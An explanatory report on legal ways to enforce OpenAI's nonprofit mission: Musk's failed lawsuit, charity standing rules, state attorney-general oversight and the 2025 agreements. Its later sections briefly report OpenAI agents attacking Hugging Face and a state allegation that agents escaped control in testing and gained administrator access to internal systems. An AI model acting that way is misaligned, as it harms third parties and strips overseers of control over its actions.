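A founder or donor who sues can make executives hand over documents and testify under oath, without needing a majority as a director does. Elon Musk took a suit over OpenAI's charitable purpose to trial. He lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose.

### What a suit needs

Anyone who sues must have standing. In US federal courts, this requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Many statutes also specify who may sue under them.

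The claimant must also identify a legal wrong, such as a broken contract, fraud or the misuse of a charity's money. Developing AI too quickly is not in itself a legal wrong against the employees and donors who object to it.

Legislatures set deadlines for suing, called statutes of limitations, because witnesses forget and defendants need to be able to plan. The period often starts on the day the claimant discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. This is a problem for insiders, who tend to suspect a wrong long before they can prove it.

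A claimant who overcomes these obstacles still needs a remedy that the court can order. Judges readily award money or block a sale that has not happened yet, but they are much more reluctant to undo a deal that investors and employees have already relied on.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

States leave enforcement of a charity's mission mainly to the attorney general. A charity has no owners, its donors no longer own the money they gave, and its employees' contracts cover pay and duties, not the mission. The public is supposed to benefit, but if anyone could sue, charities would spend much of their income on lawyers.

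Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court allowed trustees of an osteopathic college to sue, and extended the right to anyone with a "sufficient special interest". The court recognised that an attorney general cannot watch every charity. It also thought trustees were unlikely to bring too many lawsuits, because they are few and already have a duty to manage the charity's affairs. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounted this history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

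Donors usually argue that they have a special interest because they created a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to that purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates one, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. In 2005 a California appeal court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the foundation had endowed. The foundation said the university had failed to appoint anyone with the right qualifications.

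Employees are in a weaker position than donors, because a researcher who took a lower salary for the sake of a lab's mission has not given the lab property for a stated purpose. Employees can sue over their own injuries, such as an unlawful dismissal, but to enforce the mission they normally have to persuade someone else to sue.

California also lets a charity's current directors and officers, and "relators" (private people authorised by the attorney general), sue over some kinds of misconduct. Directors lose this right when they leave the board, which is often when they start to speak freely.

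### Musk's role and his two suits

Musk and Altman co-chaired OpenAI when it began. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter in the early years and $12.7 million for office rent. He never signed a gift agreement setting conditions.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to doubt that donations could pay for the computing power they needed. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". That September he lost patience with the others' plans and told them to start a company on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board five months later but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

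Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June. Dworetzky's *Before the bell rings* recounts that he sued again in federal court on 5 August, with new lawyers and new legal theories. By November he had added Microsoft as a defendant and two fellow plaintiffs, his AI company xAI and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis. Together they made 26 claims. They also listed California's attorney general as a defendant because he had not responded to their efforts to enlist him as a plaintiff.

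### The injunction refused in March 2025

OpenAI was by then planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have kept things as they were until trial, but Gonzalez Rogers refused it on 4 March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives her reasons, which show that a well-funded insider can fail in many ways.

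The plaintiffs said OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors, but the judge gave little weight to the newspaper articles they relied on. They also objected to links between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, but the two people involved had already left OpenAI's board. Musk and Zilis also accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing, or approving transactions in which they had a financial interest. California law lets a charity's members bring that claim, but the judge held that only current members could sue, and Musk and Zilis were former members. They had asked the attorney general to make them relators, who can sue on the state's behalf, but had received no answer.

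The claim of breach of charitable trust came closest to winning an injunction. Gonzalez Rogers found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" of a promise to remain a nonprofit, but there was no contract, and some evidence implied that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a business himself. She called his chance of winning "a toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction. In February he had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers, and she thought this weakened his argument that a change of ownership would do irreparable harm.

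The judge's order was still a partial success for Musk. She agreed that the public suffers serious harm if a charity uses tax-subsidised donations to turn itself into a business, and she offered an early trial on that point because the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. A month later she scheduled the trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). OpenAI now had to plan its restructuring knowing a court might examine it.

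### The former employees' brief

The twelve former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025 did so by asking to file a brief in Musk's case. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. They sought to act as *amici curiae* (friends of the court), who offer a judge information or arguments without becoming parties. Friends of the court do not need standing, but they cannot demand a remedy or appeal, and the judge is free to ignore them.

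The former employees argued that control by the nonprofit was essential to OpenAI's mission and that giving it up would violate that mission. They also said that managers had stressed OpenAI's unusual structure when recruiting people and had assured them that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Musk's emails could show what the founders promised one another, but he could not have given evidence about what staff were told, because he had left the board before most of these employees arrived.

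OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain in place. Less than four weeks later it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it was negotiating at the time with two attorneys general, who had far more power over it than the signatories did. The brief probably did more to inform the public debate than to change the lawsuit. The signatories avoided the cost of a trial, and because they had made no claim against OpenAI, it could not file a counterclaim against them.

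### The ruling that a donor could sue

In October 2025 OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. It argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk in any case had not given his money to OpenAI directly. Much of it had gone through donor-advised funds, accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor who pays into one gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money, and can only advise the firm where to send it.

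She rejected both arguments in January 2026. She ruled that a donor who creates a trust has a special interest in its purpose, and that Musk did not lose that interest by using an intermediary that followed his advice. If he had, a large share of charitable gifts would be much harder to enforce. She left it to a trial to decide whether he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

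The federal trial judge's reading of California law may be the most useful part of the case for other donors, though it does not help employees. Other courts do not have to follow it, but a donor's lawyer can now cite it.

### The trial and the verdict

Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, which left claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). He also accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

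Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charity, an end to the for-profit structure, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI told the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, that he had made some of these demands at the last minute, and called them a "legal ambush" (Fortune, 2026). Ten days before the trial, she complained that both sides kept changing their positions and questioned whether she had the authority to give Musk what he wanted (Atkins, 2026, *'Constantly Shifting'*). So he might have proved every allegation and still received much less than he had asked for.

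On 27 April 2026 the judge seated nine jurors from a pool of 40, according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026). Their verdict would be advisory, so she would make the final decision. On 18 May, after three weeks of trial, the jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

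#### When Musk should have known

The trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so he would be too late if he knew or should have known of the breach before August 2021. The unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit.

Musk had received ample warning. In August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit company, and in March 2019 he sent him a draft of the announcement. Musk replied to neither, though he asked Altman to make clear that he, Musk, had no financial interest in the new company. In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

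Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it was going. His claim has some merit. Altman had told him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", although the cap on their returns was above $250 billion. Nothing in the court record suggests that Altman told him how large the cap was or mentioned that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its intellectual property and staff to the business. Musk said he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023, the year Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion.

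The jurors evidently did not believe Musk. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). His September 2020 post must have been hard to explain away, because it made much the same complaint as his lawsuit.

An insider who sees an organisation drifting from its purpose must choose between suing before the change is clear and waiting at the risk of missing the deadline. If a founder had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that its nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. By the time the change was unmistakable, Musk's deadline to sue had passed. Attorneys general have more time, since California's has ten years to sue over a charitable trust.

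### What the verdict left open

The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly.

Both sides have claimed more than the jury decided. Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that the two men had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", according to the Daily Journal. Savitt is closer to the truth on one point, because the jurors had to reject Musk's account of what he knew and when to reach their verdict. But they gave no opinion on what OpenAI had promised him.

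Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* identifies another unsettled issue, which is whether a donor can rely on an unwritten understanding among founders instead of a formal gift agreement. Until a court settles it, anyone who gives money to a lab on conditions should put them in writing.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". His prospects look poor because the date he discovered the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

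The rest of Musk's case continued in Oakland. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a senior judge from Alabama to mediate the antitrust claims and any others that had not reached a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the antitrust claims would get far, given how sceptical Gonzalez Rogers had been of them.

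### Documents, delay and cost

Musk won none of the remedies he sought, but his lawyers obtained documents that had not come out through open letters or newspaper reporting. The most damaging were Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, shortly after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by turning it into a company without him. He also wrote that if they did so within three months, their assurance would have been a lie. But Brockman was arguing with himself in these notes, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until more than a year later.

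The documents also included a March 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. At the trial, Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

It is less clear whether the suit slowed OpenAI down. It created uncertainty about the company's restructuring and its plans for a stock market listing for more than two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026). But OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, six months before the trial, and investors valued it at $852 billion by the time of the verdict.

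Few insiders could afford a lawsuit like Musk's. He paid for nearly two years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI countersued, accusing him of a long campaign of harassment. Gonzalez Rogers allowed that claim to go forward, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. A former researcher living on savings would have to weigh the risk of a similar countersuit.

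### A competitor in court

OpenAI argued throughout that Musk was using the courts to help xAI, which he founded in 2023. In his opening statement, Savitt told the jurors it was too late to "gin up something to harm a competitor", as Time (2026) reported. There was evidence for this view, as Musk had tried to buy OpenAI while asking a judge to stop it from becoming a business, and xAI was one of the plaintiffs in the antitrust claims. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that Musk's goal was the suit itself, whether or not he won.

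Musk's best reply was that he had asked for the money to go to OpenAI's charity, not to himself. This only partly answers the objection, because disrupting OpenAI would have helped its rival xAI whoever received the money. But whether OpenAI broke a promise does not depend on his motives. People whose only interest in a charity is its mission seldom have both the standing and the money to sue, so plaintiffs who reach court will often have something else to gain.

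### Sweet Briar and Cooper Union

Two American colleges faced lawsuits in 2015 over their obligations to their founders' purposes. In both cases a public official was involved, and the critics got more than Musk did.

Sweet Briar, a women's college in Virginia, announced in March 2015 that it would close that summer for lack of money. Its alumnae raised funds and hired lawyers, but the most important plaintiff was Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for the surrounding county. She relied on a state law on charitable fundraising that allowed county attorneys to go to court over the misuse of donations. She also argued that the college held its property in trust under the will of its founder, who had wanted a permanent school for women there. Mark Herring, the state's attorney general, disputed her authority to enforce the trust.

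The local judge briefly barred the college from using donations to close, but he declined to stop the closure because he thought trust law did not apply to a corporation. On 9 June Virginia's Supreme Court ruled that trust law could apply to a corporation and sent the case back to him. The two sides settled within two weeks, with Herring as mediator. The alumnae promised $12 million, and Herring agreed to release restrictions on $16 million of the endowment. New leaders who wanted to keep the college open replaced the president and most of the board. Sweet Briar enrolled students that autumn and was still teaching a decade later.

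Cooper Union, a college of art, architecture and engineering in New York, had charged its undergraduates no tuition for generations. In 2013 its trustees decided to charge students entering from autumn 2014. A committee of professors, alumni and students sued, arguing that the founder's deed of trust required free education. The committee's standing to enforce the deed was doubtful, but the state attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, certainly had standing, and he opened an investigation of the college's finances.

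Schneiderman announced a settlement in September 2015. The trustees accepted an independent financial monitor, added students to the board, and set up a committee to plan a return to free tuition. The settlement gave them an enforceable duty to work towards the free education the critics had asked for, but it did not require them to stop charging. Students were still paying a year later, and in 2018 the college adopted a plan to restore full scholarships for everyone over ten years.

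Sweet Briar's supporters had some advantages over Musk. They sued within weeks of the announcement, so their suit could not be called late. They wanted the court to prevent a closure that had not yet happened, and the alumnae could pay to keep the college open. OpenAI's business already had investors and employees with shares, and no group of donors could have replaced the billions of dollars it had raised from investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also negotiated the structure that Musk wanted the court to dismantle.

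### The suit against five AI developers

Outsiders have since brought an unfair competition claim, which does not depend on a charity or a broken promise. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Musk runs, in a San Francisco court. Their suit, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, alleges that the companies are building systems they cannot control and that those systems are already breaking the law.

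California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since 2004, a private organisation suing under the law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The defendants will probably challenge the groups' standing under this test. If the groups win, they can get a court order to stop the practice, but no damages or penalties.

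In the complaint, the groups rely heavily on disclosures by the companies and their leaders to show that the companies knew of the danger. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face and press reports of other attacks by AI agents.

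An executive can know about a risk without breaking the law, and an executive's guess about the future proves little about what a product does now. The reported attacks are better evidence, because a judge can ask whether each one was illegal and who was responsible. The groups also need to propose an order that a judge could enforce. "Defendants must be stopped", the wording in their introduction, would be difficult to supervise, but a ban on testing hacking agents without outside checks would not be.

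Lawsuits like this could make executives more guarded, since their lawyers will tell them that any public warning may be used as evidence. Companies will find it harder to keep quiet in a share prospectus, because securities law requires them to tell investors about the serious risks they know of.

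## Complaints to state attorneys general

A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without having donated to it, and has more time to sue than Elon Musk had. Insiders who lack the money or standing for a lawsuit can complain to an attorney general, who has both. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees asked two attorneys general to stop the company's restructuring. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that the former employees objected to most.

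### What an attorney general can do

OpenAI answers to two attorneys general because its founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware and ran it from California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

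An attorney general can demand a charity's documents before deciding whether to sue, while private claimants normally have to file a case first. Charities usually have to notify the attorney general before they dispose of most of their assets. Some deals, such as sales of nonprofit hospitals in California, need the attorney general's consent. In others, the attorney general can object and ask a court to block the deal. If directors have misused a charity's money, the attorney general can sue to recover the money, remove the directors or, in extreme cases, dissolve the organisation.

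Many disputes end before anyone goes to court. Investors dislike putting money into a deal that a state may try to undo, so an attorney general can often win concessions just by threatening to object.

People who complain to an attorney general give up control of the dispute. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected and have many other duties. They negotiate in private and may have goals the complainants do not share, such as keeping a large employer in the state.

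### The plan of December 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares in the corporation and paid for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

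In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI said it wanted to change its structure mainly to make itself easier to invest in. Under the structure it had adopted in 2019, it could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and those who did invest had insisted that the structure change soon. Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a single year.

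The former employees who wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in April 2025 were trying to influence investigations of OpenAI that had been under way for months. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review on 9 October 2024, after the press reported that a restructuring was likely. In October 2025, Bonta said that his office had been investigating for a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

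### "Not For Private Gain"

On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, later called EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reported that a group that included former employees sent a 25-page letter to both attorneys general the following week and published it on 23 April.

The second group called its campaign "Not For Private Gain", after a phrase in OpenAI's founding documents. One of its leaders was Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signatories to the group's letter, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The published list now has ten former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Other signatories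 included three Nobel laureates (the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz) and several professors of corporate and nonprofit law.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) distinguished building artificial general intelligence (AGI) from OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The signatories argued that control of a leading AI company was worth more for that purpose than any sum of money. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for nuclear safety selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

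They also objected to OpenAI's argument that it needed a new structure to keep up with its rivals. They argued that OpenAI's founders had accepted some competitive disadvantage when they chose nonprofit control. If the company now claimed that humanity would be better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first, it had to explain why, and its best reason was the nonprofit control it wanted to abandon.

OpenAI's reply was reasonable, since a nonprofit that controls a failing lab has little influence over AGI. But the signatories pointed out that investors had mainly complained about the unfamiliar caps on their profits, and that OpenAI had never explained why removing the caps also required ending nonprofit control. Later events support the signatories, since OpenAI kept nonprofit control, abolished the caps and still raised money at a valuation of $852 billion.

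The signatories also made an argument well suited to the attorneys general. Because attorneys general supervise charities, they would lose most of their power over the company if the nonprofit lost control of it. Only shareholders could then sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, and shareholders have little reason to bring a suit that would reduce profits.

The letter contained 13 questions for the attorneys general to put to OpenAI. The signatories also asked them to stop the restructuring, preserve a list of safeguards, and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

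### OpenAI keeps nonprofit control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would appoint its directors and be able to remove them. In its letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI repeated Altman's account of consultations with civic leaders and the attorneys general. It added that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding in line with the company's revenue and profits, but did not explain why the board had been willing to give up that control five months earlier.

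The coalition had made arguments about how far Bonta's authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI declined to address these points during what it called "productive cooperation" with the two states, which left it free to contest Bonta's authority later. That presumably gave him a reason to prefer a negotiated agreement to a lawsuit.

The attorneys general probably influenced the reversal more than the letters did. They could have asked a court to block the deal, and OpenAI had investors waiting for it to close. The Delaware Department of Justice says the company changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. This is the officials' own account, but it is consistent with the pressure OpenAI was under. The signatories may still have made it harder for the officials to accept the December plan, which two prominent economists had by then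 publicly opposed.

OpenAI's opponents kept pressing the company because the word "control" could mean very little in the final documents. In August, more than 100 people and organisations signed another letter asking OpenAI to be more open about its plans, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group that helped lead the campaign.

### The agreements of October 2025

Bonta and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. OpenAI completed the restructuring at once. These are the main conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), with "the Foundation" for the nonprofit and "the company" for the public benefit corporation:

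| Condition | Who carries it out | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board | As long as the Foundation holds its special Class N shares, which its board may give up |
| The company's directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security | The company's board | No end date; the rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation |
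| The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model | The committee | No end date; the attorney general gets notice of any material change to its authority |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | The Foundation's board | No end date |
| Another Foundation director serves only on the Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Due within a year, by 28 October 2026 |
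| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board, which decides who counts as independent | No end date |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The company; the Foundation's board settles disagreements | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end it |
| The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission | The company | At least once a year |
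| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a move out of California | The Foundation | No end date |

Bonta can take any dispute over these conditions to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so neither a new attorney general nor a new chief executive can cancel it alone. This makes it much more durable than Google's pledge on weapons.

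The agreement also has weaknesses. It sets no penalty for a breach and gives former employees and the public no right to enforce it. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, which would give him time to go to court, but he could not veto the change himself. The committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer helps provide it.

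Bonta also got OpenAI to agree to keep both headquarters in California, so long as its directors' duties allow it. The former employees had not asked for this. The agreement opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. It isn't clear whether Bonta gave up anything on safety or profits in return, but a former employee who writes to an attorney general can expect the state's economic interests to influence any settlement.

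Jennings obtained similar commitments for Delaware. She had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, which few private objectors could afford to do.

### What the objectors got

The outcome can be compared with the requests in the letter of April 2025:

| Request | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stop the restructuring | It went ahead in a different form |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can halt a release on safety grounds, but no longer manages the business |
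| Put the mission above every other goal | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| Let the attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest enforce the mission | The attorneys general can enforce their agreements; nobody else gained a right to do so |
| Cap investors' profits and use the rest for the public | No caps; the Foundation got 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years |
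| Keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and to help it | The company adopted the charter that contains this promise, but left it out of its certificate of incorporation |
| Leave AGI in the nonprofit's hands | Refused |
| Remove directors who undermined the decision | Neither state required this |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring "a substantial improvement" on the plan of December 2024, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The group most valued the rule on safety decisions and the power to halt a release. Both attorneys general had required OpenAI to adopt these measures, so the company could not weaken them without risking legal action.

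The financial result is harder to judge because outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit's new stake is worth more than what it gave up. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps, and OpenAI has never published the details of those caps. The new stake is worth $130 billion, while the press had reported in January 2025 that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion. The organisers also noticed that the Foundation receives extra shares only if the company grows very quickly, which gives it a reason not to slow the company down, even though its safety committee may sometimes need to.

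Their main worry was that the two boards overlapped, so most directors would be judging themselves. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Investors could use such a vote to remove a director who they think gives the mission too much weight, though the Foundation's own shares make the vote harder to win.

### The first year

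OpenAI's critics marked the anniversary of the agreements with a website called the *OpenAI Report Card*. They accepted that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but thought it had ignored the intent behind them. The Foundation's board had grown to 11 people, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The nine included two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026.

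The critics also listed business deals that could divide directors' loyalties. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. OpenAI had promised Bonta "robust" policies on conflicts of interest. A director can lawfully own part of a supplier, so whether OpenAI broke that promise depends on who approved the contracts and what they knew, which the list of shareholdings does not show.

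The critics sometimes overstated the agreement's safety requirements. They wrote that it requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, but it does not. The organisers of "Not For Private Gain" had listed this among the voluntary steps they hoped OpenAI would take. The critics also complained that OpenAI had removed the word "safety" from its mission statement. But the agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the passage the organisers quoted from that certificate in 2025 does not contain the word.

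Their strongest complaint was that OpenAI had broken up several safety teams, including one called Preparedness shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That would not breach the agreement either. Bonta and Jennings had specified who would make decisions about safety, but not how many safety researchers OpenAI had to employ or how it had to test its models.

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

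On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board but not to the company's. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who specialises in keeping advanced AI under human control. The Foundation appointed him seven weeks before its deadline to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board.

The *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed his appointment as a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing gives that view some support, because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the day before, and Bonta's office said that month that it was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. But boards rarely choose a director in a day, so Coxon's posts are very unlikely to have been the cause, and OpenAI had to find someone by the late October deadline anyway. At most, public alarm can explain why the board chose a well-known safety researcher over another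 banker, and perhaps the timing of the announcement.

The formal condition and the criticism seem to have worked together here. OpenAI could have answered the criticism with a statement if there had been no condition to meet, and without the criticism it might have met the condition by choosing someone much less likely to question its managers. "Not For Private Gain" had asked in 2025 for a new director with relevant expertise, which Christiano has.

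OpenAI has met Jennings's version of the condition, which was that the Foundation should have two directors outside the company's board. But the California Department of Justice wrote that "at least one current NFP director" would join the committee's chair in serving only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, the word "current" means that someone who was already a director in October 2025 should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, though the difference is small.

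### New investigations

In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition had some basis for asking, since Bonta had agreed not to object on condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete. Bracy reported that by July Bonta's office had confirmed to the coalition that it was investigating OpenAI.

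By then many other states had become involved, mostly under consumer protection laws that apply to any business. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported in June that New York had demanded documents on advertising, health data and the treatment of children. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman the same month. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Staff who raised concerns could therefore become important witnesses. After the attack on Hugging Face, a group of states including Pennsylvania also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

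Delaware followed in the autumn. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. She had warned a year earlier that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The subpoena shows that her interest in OpenAI did not end with the restructuring, though it doesn't mean that she has found a breach.

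### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. He did not base his claims on the 2025 agreement.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and its allies had sued five AI developers under the same law. One of their lawyers was Tyler Whitmer, an organiser of "Not For Private Gain". Unlike those plaintiffs, Bonta does not have to show that he lost money or property, and he can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

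A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Local governments in California sued former makers of lead paint for public nuisance, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Applying the claim to AI agents is new. OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face is over and that it harmed one company, not the public. California Attorney General Bonta's best answer is that the danger continues. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that some of them gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

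#### Evidence about OpenAI's culture

The state's lawyers blame the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. A bad culture is not itself illegal, but evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings could help show that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI also told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Evidence that its own staff knew otherwise could support the state's charge that it deceived customers.

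The employee evidence that the state has quoted so far is not strong enough for this. The statement about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" is a general warning about the speed of AI development. Its signatories were not describing OpenAI's test environment or a manager who overruled them. Internal messages would be much more useful, but the state's lawyers say they have struggled to get them. They allege that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with mostly public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. An attorney general's power to demand documents is weaker than it looks, because a court may have to enforce the demand if a company resists. A former employee who can describe what is missing would be especially valuable to the state.

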